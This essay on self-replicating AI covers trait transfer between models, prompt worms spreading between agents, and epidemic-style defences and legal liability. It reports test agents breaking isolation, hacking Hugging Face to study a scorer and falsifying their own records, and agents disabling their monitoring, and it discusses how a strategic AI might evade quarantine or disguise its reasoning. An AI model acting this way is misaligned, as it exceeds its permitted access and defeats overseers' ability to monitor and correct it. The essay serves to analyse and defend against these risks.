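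Sperber's objection fits these results well. A list of numbers does not describe an owl or what it is to love one, so the student has to supply both. The teacher's numbers seem only to determine which of the student's existing dispositions grows stronger, much as one laugh sets off another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. Number lists did not pass on a fondness for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the researchers could not produce one by directly altering a model's internal activity either. The copying is also inexact, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same.

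Behaviours spread between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which answers to everyday requests carried biases between the Gemma and GPT families, even after the researchers had removed explicit mentions of the bias. Filters did not reliably catch the bias even when their designers knew what to look for, though the paper shows that fairly simple measures of a text's meaning can reveal the topic. Skills can also pass through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters wrote answers to general questions, and a student model trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a control student's score stayed at the original 26.6%.

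### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on to a model and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so it can occur without LoRA. It may still be weaker or rarer in the larger models that Nief and colleagues used.

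The finding about context seems more important. One student model, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given that instruction and in 13% without it, not far above the original model's 9%. A trait might therefore pass from teacher to student but rarely appear in use.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, then passed the preference down ten generations through lists of numbers. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates come from three lineages, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers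 produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical lineage might keep less of the preference.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding a student's difference to the original model's activity made the original model mention owls, even without the instruction. Testers who looked only at the students' answers could have concluded that the trait was gone.

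Another lineage died out because its teacher model answered mostly in words, so the filter left its student almost nothing to train on. Such a filter is a form of selection, because it favours teachers whose text doesn't show the trait. Apart from that, a love of owls had no effect on how many students it reached, because the researchers gave each teacher exactly one. A trait passed on this way is inherited but barely counts as a replicator, because it has little influence on how many copies of it are made.

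That could change if developers train new models on web text, much of which older models wrote. A trait that led a model to write widely shared text would then reach more new models than a trait that didn't. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Self-replicating prompts

Messages can change an AI agent's behaviour without any training. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a self-replicating prompt named after the 1988 Morris worm. It spread between AI email assistants in a test environment by making each assistant copy the prompt into the emails it wrote. Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *AgentWorm* (2026) that these assistants were simplified, and that the spread stopped once an assistant no longer looked up the infected email.

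Zhang and colleagues tested a more persistent prompt on OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal AI agent that can remember things, use a computer and send messages. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They ran several separate agents on one computer and connected them through a simulated chat channel. They counted a trial as a success only if the receiving agent stored the prompt permanently, carried out its instructions after a restart and passed it on.

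Of 2,250 trials with five AI models, each allowing up to three attempts, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. At 40%, R exceeds 1 only if an infected agent reaches more than 2.5 vulnerable agents on average before somebody cleans it. At 84%, the threshold is about 1.2. Zhang and colleagues project that the prompt would soon reach most agents, but they assumed, and did not measure, that each agent meets five others in every round of conversation. People's personal agents may meet strangers' agents far less often.

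For versions of the prompt that the agents passed on in a stored file, 86% to 96% of hops succeeded. When they had to write the prompt out again, 74% did, and the average chain lasted three hops out of a possible five. The wording drifted along the chain, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer. The agents kept the gist but lost the detail, like the people redrawing a picture in Sperber's chain.

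Rewriting also produces variation, so a prompt could evolve if later agents kept the wordings that spread best. Chains of five hops are too short to show whether this happens, and the changes Zhang and colleagues describe mostly weakened the prompt.

An attacker can try to prevent this loss by designing prompts that survive summarising better. Zha and Wang (2026) report in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that they could do this, though they withhold the prompts and detailed measurements while developers fix the flaws. Their prompts passed along three-hop chains in three agent programs, and from one program to another, with no human involvement after the first message. Both AI models they tested complied every time, but that result is hard to compare with AgentWorm's 63% without the number of trials.

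Both teams used isolated test systems and left the agents' defences mostly at their default settings. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's built-in option for isolating an agent from the rest of the computer stopped their prompt completely, but that almost none of the public configurations they examined had it turned on.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents. After excluding a large spam campaign, *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched 700,000 Moltbook posts for phrases that might help a message spread, such as requests to repost it, and found them in about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. In each cluster that at first looked like an outbreak, one or a few agents had written nearly all the posts, and the messages quickly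 disappeared when those agents stopped. A keyword search could miss messages that agents had reworded, but the result suggests that putting many agents in one place is not enough to make a message spread by itself.

### Personas that people carry

People can also carry a behaviour from one AI system to another. In September 2025 Adele Lopez wrote on the forum LessWrong about public posts she had collected from people whose chatbots had taken on a mystical persona, often with talk of spirals and awakening. Some of these people posted "seeds", texts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez called this "parasitic AI" because the personas seemed to spread through their users and sometimes to harm them.

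The posts show that people pass such texts on. It is much less certain that the texts cause the personas, or that some personas have become common because they lead more people to post. Many of these users were talking to the same few models about the same subjects, so the same persona could have arisen many times independently. In that case, a seed might trigger behaviour the model was already likely to produce.

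Researchers could test this by pasting seeds into new chats with no memory of earlier ones, and pasting ordinary mystical writing of the same length into others. If both produced the persona equally often, the seeds would be adding little. If a made-up name from one seed kept appearing only in chats that received that seed, then at least the name would have been copied. To show that the persona spreads by itself, researchers would also have to find out whether people who encounter it then post their own seeds.

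Writers on LessWrong have also discussed "personality self-replicators", agents that would spread without a human carrier. An agent like OpenClaw keeps its character and instructions in text files. It could copy these to a rented server and pay a company for access to a model. If the company cut off access, the copy might switch to another provider or to a model it could run itself.

This is still a conjecture about what agents could do. One of the people who raised the idea put the chance of serious harm from it in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start. This was partly because the open-weight models of the time were poor at long tasks, so a capable agent would have to depend on a few companies. A persona that can vary and spread may also die out, as most new lineages do.

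### Are counterfeit people dangerous because they reproduce?

In his *Atlantic* essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) warned that AI lets anybody make fake people who can pass for real online. He thought even experts would find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards them. He feared a loss of control because, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce".

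A fraudster can start 10,000 fake accounts from one program, but these accounts are mass-produced, like forged banknotes, and do not reproduce themselves. If the fraudster keeps the fake personalities that bring in the most money and deletes the rest, they are under selection, but only in the way that domesticated animals are when a breeder chooses among them. Dennett feared that we would lose control of fake people, which would require a fake person that gets itself copied when nobody is managing the process, perhaps by persuading its victims to run it. The personas that Lopez described may be an early form of this. The supposed outbreaks on Moltbook look more like mass production, since they ended when a few accounts stopped posting.

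Dennett's worry about trust applies even if fake people can't reproduce by themselves. If 10,000 of them join an online debate, they do the same damage whether they copied themselves or somebody copied them. The difference matters for stopping them, because arresting the person who makes the copies prevents that person from making more but doesn't stop copies that spread by themselves.

In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) takes the danger of fake people seriously but questions the comparison with counterfeit money. He argues that counterfeiting mainly threatened the power of rulers, and that it was sometimes useful when coins were scarce. He also notes that many important transactions still happen in person, and that societies have long experience of fighting identity theft. He worries more that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance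 society. These points weaken the claim that fake people could destroy civilisation, but they do not address whether fake people can reproduce, since identity thieves have so far been human.

### What does memetics add?

In subliminal learning, a student model comes to prefer owls because it learns from data generated by an owl-loving teacher that started from the same weights. Calling the preference a meme adds little to this explanation. The preference does not affect how many students acquire it, so there is nothing more for the theory of replicators to explain.

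Memetics is more useful when a feature of the text changes how often people or agents pass it on. Suppose two chatbot personas each start with 100 users, who like them equally well. In each round, 1% of the first persona's users post a seed, while the second persona urges its users to share it and 3% do. If each seed brings in 50 new users and the old users lose interest after one round, then R, the average number of new users per existing user, is 0.5 for the first persona and 1.5 for the second. After ten rounds, the first has almost certainly disappeared and the second has about 5,800 users. Someone who studied only how one chatbot learned its persona would have no reason to expect this difference, particularly if the second persona was worse for its users.

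This prediction depends on the seeds transmitting the persona. If both personas come mainly from a quirk of one popular model, how common they are will depend on that model's popularity, and urging users to post will make little difference. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart when the company replaces the model. A persona transmitted mainly by its seeds should reappear in the new model wherever people paste them, while one that came from the old model's quirk should fade even among users who keep posting.

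## Would defences that contain blind replicators contain a strategic AI?

People have eradicated smallpox and cleared rats from hundreds of islands, but they still had not eliminated the computer worm Conficker a decade after it appeared. None of these replicators could work out what people were doing to stop it. Some of the methods people used would still work against an AI system that could, but others would mostly fail.

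### Vaccination, patching and diversity

If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, the reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − v). To bring it below 1, v has to be larger than:

1 − 1/R

For an R of 3, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. For an R of 15, a typical value for measles, it is about 93%. One dose of measles vaccine protects about 93% of the people who get it, so giving everyone a single dose would leave R at about 1.05. Two doses protect about 97%, so about 96% of people need both to reach the threshold.

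The formula also assumes that unvaccinated people are scattered evenly. If only half the children in a school have had both doses, R within that school is still nearly 8, even if national coverage is high. Measles reaches such a school only by chance, whereas a deliberate attacker would look for one.

Software patches often come too late. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that most computers vulnerable to Code Red took sixteen days to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

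Host diversity lowers R before an outbreak starts. If a worm can infect only one of four equally common operating systems, three quarters of its attempts fail, and an R of 3 on a uniform network falls to 0.75. Genetic uniformity helped a fungus destroy about 15% of the US maize crop in 1970. Most of that year's seed carried the same mitochondrial gene for male sterility, which also made the plants vulnerable to the fungus.

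### How fast does a quarantine have to be?

Quarantine cuts the contact between infected and susceptible hosts. Moore and colleagues simulated two forms of it for a worm like Code Red. Defenders could block all traffic from each address they found to be infected, or block any traffic that contained a recognisable piece of the worm.

If every network blocked infected addresses, defenders had 20 minutes to react to each new infection. A copy of the worm tried 10 addresses a second, or 12,000 in 20 minutes, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. A copy therefore infected one other machine in 20 minutes on average, so blocking it sooner kept the reproduction number (R) below 1.

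Filtering by content gave defenders two hours because the worm's copies looked alike, so a single sample was enough to block them all. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its content for every machine, filtering by content would work no better than blocking a list of addresses. An AI worm that writes a new attack for each target comes close to that case, although defenders might still recognise its model files.

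Faster worms leave far less time to respond. At 1,000 addresses a second, the filters had to respond within two minutes, and Slammer tried about 4,000 a second. Gaps in coverage also let worms spread widely. With three quarters of customer networks filtering, the Code Red-like worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, even instant filtering by the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%. Those providers covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread through the rest.

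Defences at other central points work the same way. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes conventional worms that spread through shared software packages in May and June 2026. In response to one wave, the code-hosting site GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, which protected people who had never heard of the worm.

### Why Conficker survived

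In October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker used, about a month before the worm appeared. The worm still infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. When an industry group began registering those addresses first, the creators released a version that generated 50,000 a day.

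Conficker couldn't change itself, but its creators were watching the defenders and changing it. The defenders then persuaded more than 100 internet registries to help block the new addresses. The creators eventually abandoned the worm, so nobody was adapting it any more, yet Hadi Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected. It survived because many owners didn't patch or clean their computers.

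### Smallpox and rats

In 1967 smallpox caused an estimated 10 to 15 million cases a year, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Mass vaccination alone had not been enough, since outbreaks sometimes continued even where teams had vaccinated 80% of the population. Health workers therefore searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This method suited smallpox unusually well because nearly every patient developed an obvious rash, few passed on the virus before falling ill, and the virus had no animal host. The last known outbreak, in Birmingham in 1978, almost certainly came from a laboratory.

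To eradicate an invasive species from an island, people must be able to reach every individual, remove them faster than they breed and stop others from arriving. These conditions are easier to meet on an island than on a continent. In a 2022 review, Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands, 88% of which had succeeded.

Rats make containment harder because they learn. A rat that feels ill soon after eating something new will avoid that food, so a fast poison leaves survivors that won't touch the bait. Eradication teams therefore use poisons that take days to work, so that rats don't connect the illness with the bait. In 2004 James Russell and colleagues released a single male rat with a radio collar on a small rat-free island in New Zealand. Despite using traps, bait and dogs, they needed 18 weeks to catch it, and by then it had swum 400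 metres to another island. The rat was wary and mobile, but as far as anyone knows it had no idea what its hunters were planning.

### What the defences assume

These defences work best when the threat does not watch the defender, has few methods and gives itself away by spreading.

| Assumption | Fixed replicator | Evolving replicator | Strategic replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not watch the defender | Holds, unless its authors watch | Holds for each copy, but the survivors are the ones the defence missed | Fails |
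| Its methods are limited | Holds | Holds until a useful variant arises | Limited only by its skill and resources |
| Its spread reveals it | Usually holds | Weakens if defenders remove what they detect | Fails if it can wait or spread quietly |

Fixed replicators still cause disasters when the response is slow or incomplete, as Conficker did. They can also share a weakness that defenders can exploit in every copy at once, like the check for an unregistered domain that let Marcus Hutchins stop most of WannaCry.

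A defence against an evolving replicator can favour the copies that get past it. In 2006 Swedish clinics discovered a variant of chlamydia that had lost the stretch of DNA two widely used tests detected. It was far more common in counties that relied on those tests than in counties that used a different one. Patients with the ordinary strain got treatment, while those with the variant tested negative and went on infecting others. The clinics were able to detect the variant again by changing the test, a change it could not anticipate.

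A strategic replicator might anticipate the defences used against it. Venice held ships for forty days because plague would normally appear by then, but a system that knew the rule could stay inactive until day forty-one. It could also spread slowly enough to look like ordinary network traffic, or leave a few copies for defenders to find so that they thought they had removed them all. It would still make mistakes, and it could act only on what it had found out.

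### Guarding against chance and against an opponent

The best way to divide a limited defence also depends on whether the threat responds to it. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared defending several sites against chance events with defending them against an adversary. They found that the defender should concentrate resources where they do the most good against chance events, but spread them out to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site against an adversary.

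Suppose a strike on either of two unprotected sites, A and B, would cause a loss of 100. A blind hazard strikes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a defender has enough guards to protect one site fully or both by half.

| Guard | Expected loss to the blind hazard | Loss to an opponent who sees the guard |
|---|---|---|
| All at A | 10 | 100 |
| 90% at A, 10% at B | 18 | 90 |
| Half at each | 50 | 50 |

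Guarding A fully works best against the hazard but worst against an opponent, who strikes B instead. Splitting the guard leaves a loss of 50 in both cases. The middle row shows the guard divided in proportion to the risk. Golany and colleagues note that this common practice is optimal in neither case.

Treating every threat as strategic would be wasteful, since against a blind hazard the expected loss from the split is 40 higher than from guarding A fully. If the defender puts the probability that the threat is an opponent at p, guarding A fully gives an expected loss of 10 + 90p. This is less than the split's 50 as long as p is below about 44%. The cut-off would be much lower if B were irreplaceable.

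An evolving replicator falls between a replicator that doesn't evolve and a strategic opponent. Suppose a defence covers point A but leaves a gap at point B. If 90% of the copies attack A and die there, the survivors are the ones that attack B, and their descendants attack B too. By then the population has lost most of its members, and the defender has had time to see the attacks shift. A strategic opponent can find B by examining the defences, without those losses or that warning.

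Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to using risk methods built for engineered systems to assess threats from people who research their options before choosing one. The same objection applies to some AI safety statistics. If an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 10,000, that rate is a fair guide to the risk of an accident but a poor guide to what the agent would do if it were waiting for a less secure environment.

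### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had started every one of the agents, and they did not copy themselves. The incident is still the best evidence so far of how capable agents behave when controls block them from reaching a goal.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. An internal research model that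 OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork drove most of the activity.

Many of these agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the messages were among those. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers found that way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. METR's explanation seems to fit better, since OpenAI says that most of the agents already had the correct answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

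Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the several chances OpenAI had to stop the activity earlier. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. In early July, the company found that someone had taken over the shared service. It rebuilt the service, which also deleted the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had found another way to communicate and get online.

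Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the break-in. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its account three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had broken further into its systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day and then stopped the tests. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

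Closing one route did not contain these agents, though it might have contained a worm that could not change its methods. The agents also modelled how a check would respond to them, although their model was wrong and the check was meant to score them, not to defend against them. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that set out to evade human defenders. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it describes them as often unreliable, and careful falsification would have been the hardest kind to find.

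The spread of the activity did reveal it, but people misread what they saw. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as agents using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. The agents also did not all act together, since some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

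### What favours the defenders

Unlike a virus, a large AI model needs specialised processors, which somebody owns and powers. OpenAI could shut down a family of models because they ran on machines it controlled, and nobody has that control over influenza. An AI system that bides its time can hide its plans, but it still needs processors to make them. The defenders' advantage shrinks as smaller models improve. Air and colleagues expect self-replication to move to cheaper, more common hardware, where containment would be much harder.

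AI systems that copy their own weights also spread slowly for now. If each attempt takes 54 minutes and one in three succeeds, as Palisade found, a copy would produce a successor about every 2.7 hours. Defenders who removed each copy sooner than that would keep R below 1. A human team could do that, but only if it noticed the copies.

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Providers could fix part of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance.

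People can also inspect an AI system much more closely than a wild pathogen. Developers can save an exact copy, run it thousands of times and read the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read this reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but they were not running on those tests. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has studied this incident closely and the next one may look different. METR found that the agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even when they aimed to falsify their actions. Monitors would be much less useful if later systems learned to disguise their reasoning.

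Inspecting the files is less informative. Defenders can recognise an exact copy of known weights by the file's fingerprint, but changing a single number changes the fingerprint, and nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by reading its billions of weights. Testing the model helps only if it behaves the same way outside the test. Even Ofria's Avida programs, which had no mind, behaved differently in tests than they did elsewhere.

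### Which defences carry over?

Of the defences used against blind replicators, isolation carries over best to a strategic AI, because it does not require defenders to recognise the threat. Even a clever worm cannot reach a machine with no network connection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the Toronto worm and concludes that dividing up networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and patching would all still break the paths it spreads along. However, agents that do useful work need some connections, and each one is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, exploited a service that was there to let them install software.

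One barrier is therefore not enough, and OpenAI now recommends several independent ones. If three such barriers each fail against one attack in ten, all three fail against one in 1,000. But if a single stolen password opens all three, they fail together against one attack in ten, and a strategic attacker would look for that password.

Patching still helps, but the immunity threshold becomes harder to reach. Suppose R would be 15 on an unpatched network, and defenders have patched 95% of machines against each of ten flaws, independently. If a worm can use only one of the flaws, 95% of machines are immune to it and R falls to 0.75. If it can use any of the ten, only about 60% are immune and R is still about 6. Defenders would also have to patch faster, since the Toronto worm could use newly published information to exploit flaws.

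Host diversity loses much of its value for the same reason. The Toronto worm spread across Windows, Linux and smaller devices. Filters that look for a known piece of code would do badly against a system that rewrites its attacks.

Detection needs the most change. Defenders can't count on a strategic system to reveal itself by spreading fast, so they would have to watch the resources it needs, such as processors, electricity, large transfers and rented servers. They should also inspect at random times, because a system can prepare for inspections it can predict. The system must also be unable to tamper with the monitors. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October cases in which agents weakened their monitoring during routine work because they took ordinary instructions as permission.

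Eradication could work for a model that exists only on its developer's servers, much as it works against invasive species on islands they can't swim back to. It would probably fail for an open-weight model. Even if defenders found and deleted every running copy, inactive copies would remain on thousands of private disks, where they would be hard to detect, and anyone who had one could start the outbreak again.

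## Who is responsible when code or an organism spreads by itself?

A worm or a virus cannot pay damages or go to prison, and the person who made or released it may not have intended or even expected the harm. Robert Morris did not intend his worm to crash computers, and the scientists who brought cane toads to Queensland thought they were helping farmers. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how much of the harm a person must have intended or foreseen to be legally responsible for it.

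### United States v. Morris

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The provision they used applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its authorized use, causing losses of $1,000 or more within a year. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the damage as well as the access, and that the government therefore had to prove he meant to cause a loss.

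In 1991 the Second Circuit rejected Morris's argument and held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. The government relied on the comma after "authorization", which separates the access from the damage, but the judges did not think a comma could settle the matter. They gave more weight to an earlier version of the law. In 1984 Congress had written "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and wrote it only once, before the access. Congress also wanted to protect people who stumble into someone else's files, which is a reason to require intent for the access but not for the damage. The court ruled against Morris even though he had some support from a House committee, which had described the offence as "malicious damage".

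Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access. The trial judge reasoned that even if this was true when Morris inserted the worm, he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account. This reasoning matters for anything that copies itself, because the judge treated the copies' break-ins as Morris's own.

The court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site from $200 to more than $53,000, so the fine would not have covered the worst-hit site's costs.

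Other defendants have tried Morris's argument. The legal scholar Kerr notes in the *NYU Law Review* that disputes about state of mind under such laws have arisen only where the offence also requires damage. In these disputes, defendants admit that they knew they had no authorization but deny that they intended harm. Since Morris's case, Congress has divided the offence by state of mind. For a first offence, the maximum is generally ten years in prison for intentionally causing damage by sending code, five for breaking in and recklessly causing damage, and one for breaking in and causing damage without being reckless.

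### Who paid for NotPetya?

The United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but none has stood trial. Some victims sought payment from their insurers instead. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

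A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, so it did not cover an attack delivered through a civilian firm's accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's Supreme Court could decide the case.

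The courts could thus decide who bore the loss without deciding who was to blame. But they were interpreting a contract, and insurers can change their contracts. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. The next company in Merck's position may therefore be unable to sue its attacker or claim on its insurance.

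### Keeping dangerous things at one's own risk

English law has an older rule that can make people liable for harm they neither intended nor carelessly caused. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts but didn't block them properly, and when the reservoir was filled, water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. The rule, as the judge in the lower court had put it, is that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

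The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land, so the victim does not have to prove fault. It seems to fit organisms and worms, but later judges narrowed it. The use of the land must be unusual, and since *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of damage that occurred. A landowner can also avoid liability if a stranger deliberately caused the escape. Australia's High Court went further in 1994 and absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence.

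In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the court applied the rule to a foot-and-mouth virus that it assumed had escaped from a laboratory and infected nearby cattle. Auctioneers who lost business when the authorities closed the local markets sued, but their claim failed because the virus had not damaged their property. The farmers whose cattle caught it had a much stronger claim. Self-propagating harm creates many victims like the auctioneers, such as people who missed hospital appointments because of WannaCry even though it had not infected their own computers.

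### The rabbit viruses in court

The penalty for releasing an organism can bear little relation to how far it spreads. In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, infected two rabbits with myxoma virus to clear his walled estate near Dreux. The disease escaped the estate and, by one common estimate, killed 45% of France's wild rabbits and 35% of its domestic ones within about a year. Histories of the episode report that a court fined him 5,000 francs in 1955, worth about $14 at the time. The following year he received a gold medal with a dead rabbit on one side. Farmers and foresters were grateful, although rabbit breeders and hunters had lost a great deal.

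In 1954, Britain made it an offence to knowingly use an infected rabbit to spread myxomatosis. That law punishes deliberate spreading, so it would not apply to someone whose precautions failed.

In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus escaped to the mainland in October, probably carried by flies, and killed millions of rabbits. No court seems to have held anyone liable. The next year the government approved the virus for rabbit control and deliberately released it at many other sites.

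It did so under the Biological Control Act 1984, which Parliament had passed because of an earlier lawsuit. Government scientists had planned to release insects against Paterson's curse, a weed that poisons livestock but gives bees good nectar. Beekeepers and graziers who valued the plant obtained an injunction in 1980. The Act lets the government approve a control organism after public consultation, after which nobody can sue over the release. The Act works well for reaching decisions, but anyone who loses from an approved release bears that loss for the public benefit.

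New Zealand refused to import calicivirus in 1997. Some farmers smuggled it in within weeks, and the government, unable to contain the virus, soon legalized its use. Nobody seems to have been convicted of bringing it in.

European Union law on invasive species depends less on finding a culprit. Regulation 1143/2014 bans people from importing, keeping, breeding, selling or releasing species listed as a concern to the whole Union. Member states must also take steps to prevent unintentional spread, including spread through gross negligence. When officials detect a listed species that is new to a country, the state must notify the European Commission and generally start eradicating it within three months, whoever brought it. The state should then try to recover the cost from whoever was responsible. Acting before settling responsibility matters because a population that doubles every month would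 be eight times larger after a three-month delay.

### Five grounds, three people and one agent

Suppose a company finds in its own tests that agents built on its model can set up working copies of themselves, and then publishes the model's weights. A hobbyist trains away the model's refusals, adds software for starting copies, and puts this version online. A shopkeeper downloads it and tells it to keep an online shop running whatever happens. When the shop's server fails, the agent breaks into other firms' computers and runs copies of itself there, although neither the company, the hobbyist nor the shopkeeper told it to break into anything.

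| Ground | What has to be shown | Developer | Modifier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person meant to cause the access or the harm | No | Only if the copying software was meant for other people's machines | No |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Possible, given the test results | Strong if the modifier knew of them | Weak without a warning |
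| Negligence | A reasonable person would have taken more care | Possible | Strong | Depends on what the user could have known |
| Strict liability | The harm came from something the person must answer for | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Failure to recall | The person learned of the spread and did too little | Can warn people but cannot delete their copies | Can withdraw the version | Can stop copies on the shop's own machines |

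The Morris ruling would not help much here, because prosecutors using the same provision would still have to prove that someone intended the access. Morris built his worm to break in, but the shopkeeper only wanted a working shop, so intent would be hard to prove even if the copies did far more damage than Morris's worm.

Negligence does not require anyone to have wanted the break-ins. American judges sometimes test it with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if:

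B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. If spending $50,000 would have made the model much harder to misuse and prevented a 1% chance of a $20 million loss, the developer should have spent it, because the expected loss was $200,000.

For something that copies itself, L depends on the reproduction number, R. Suppose each break-in costs its victim $10,000. If R is 0.5, one initial break-in leads to an average of two in total, for a loss of $20,000. If R is 0.9, it leads to an average of ten, for a loss of $100,000. If R is above 1, the loss may be limited only by the number of vulnerable machines. A developer would need a good estimate of R to know which precautions were worth their cost, and nobody has a reliable one yet. That uncertainty is a reason to take more care, but it also makes it hard for a court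 to say what a reasonable developer would have done.

The developer's best defence is probably that the hobbyist's changes caused the harm, not the release. Courts sometimes treat a later person's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. The defence is weaker when a careful person would have guarded against that act, and developers know that people alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests.

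Strict liability depends heavily on how each law is written. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others, as the hobbyist may have done, can count as its manufacturer, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not compensate firms for damage to their business property, so the firms in this example would have to rely on other law.

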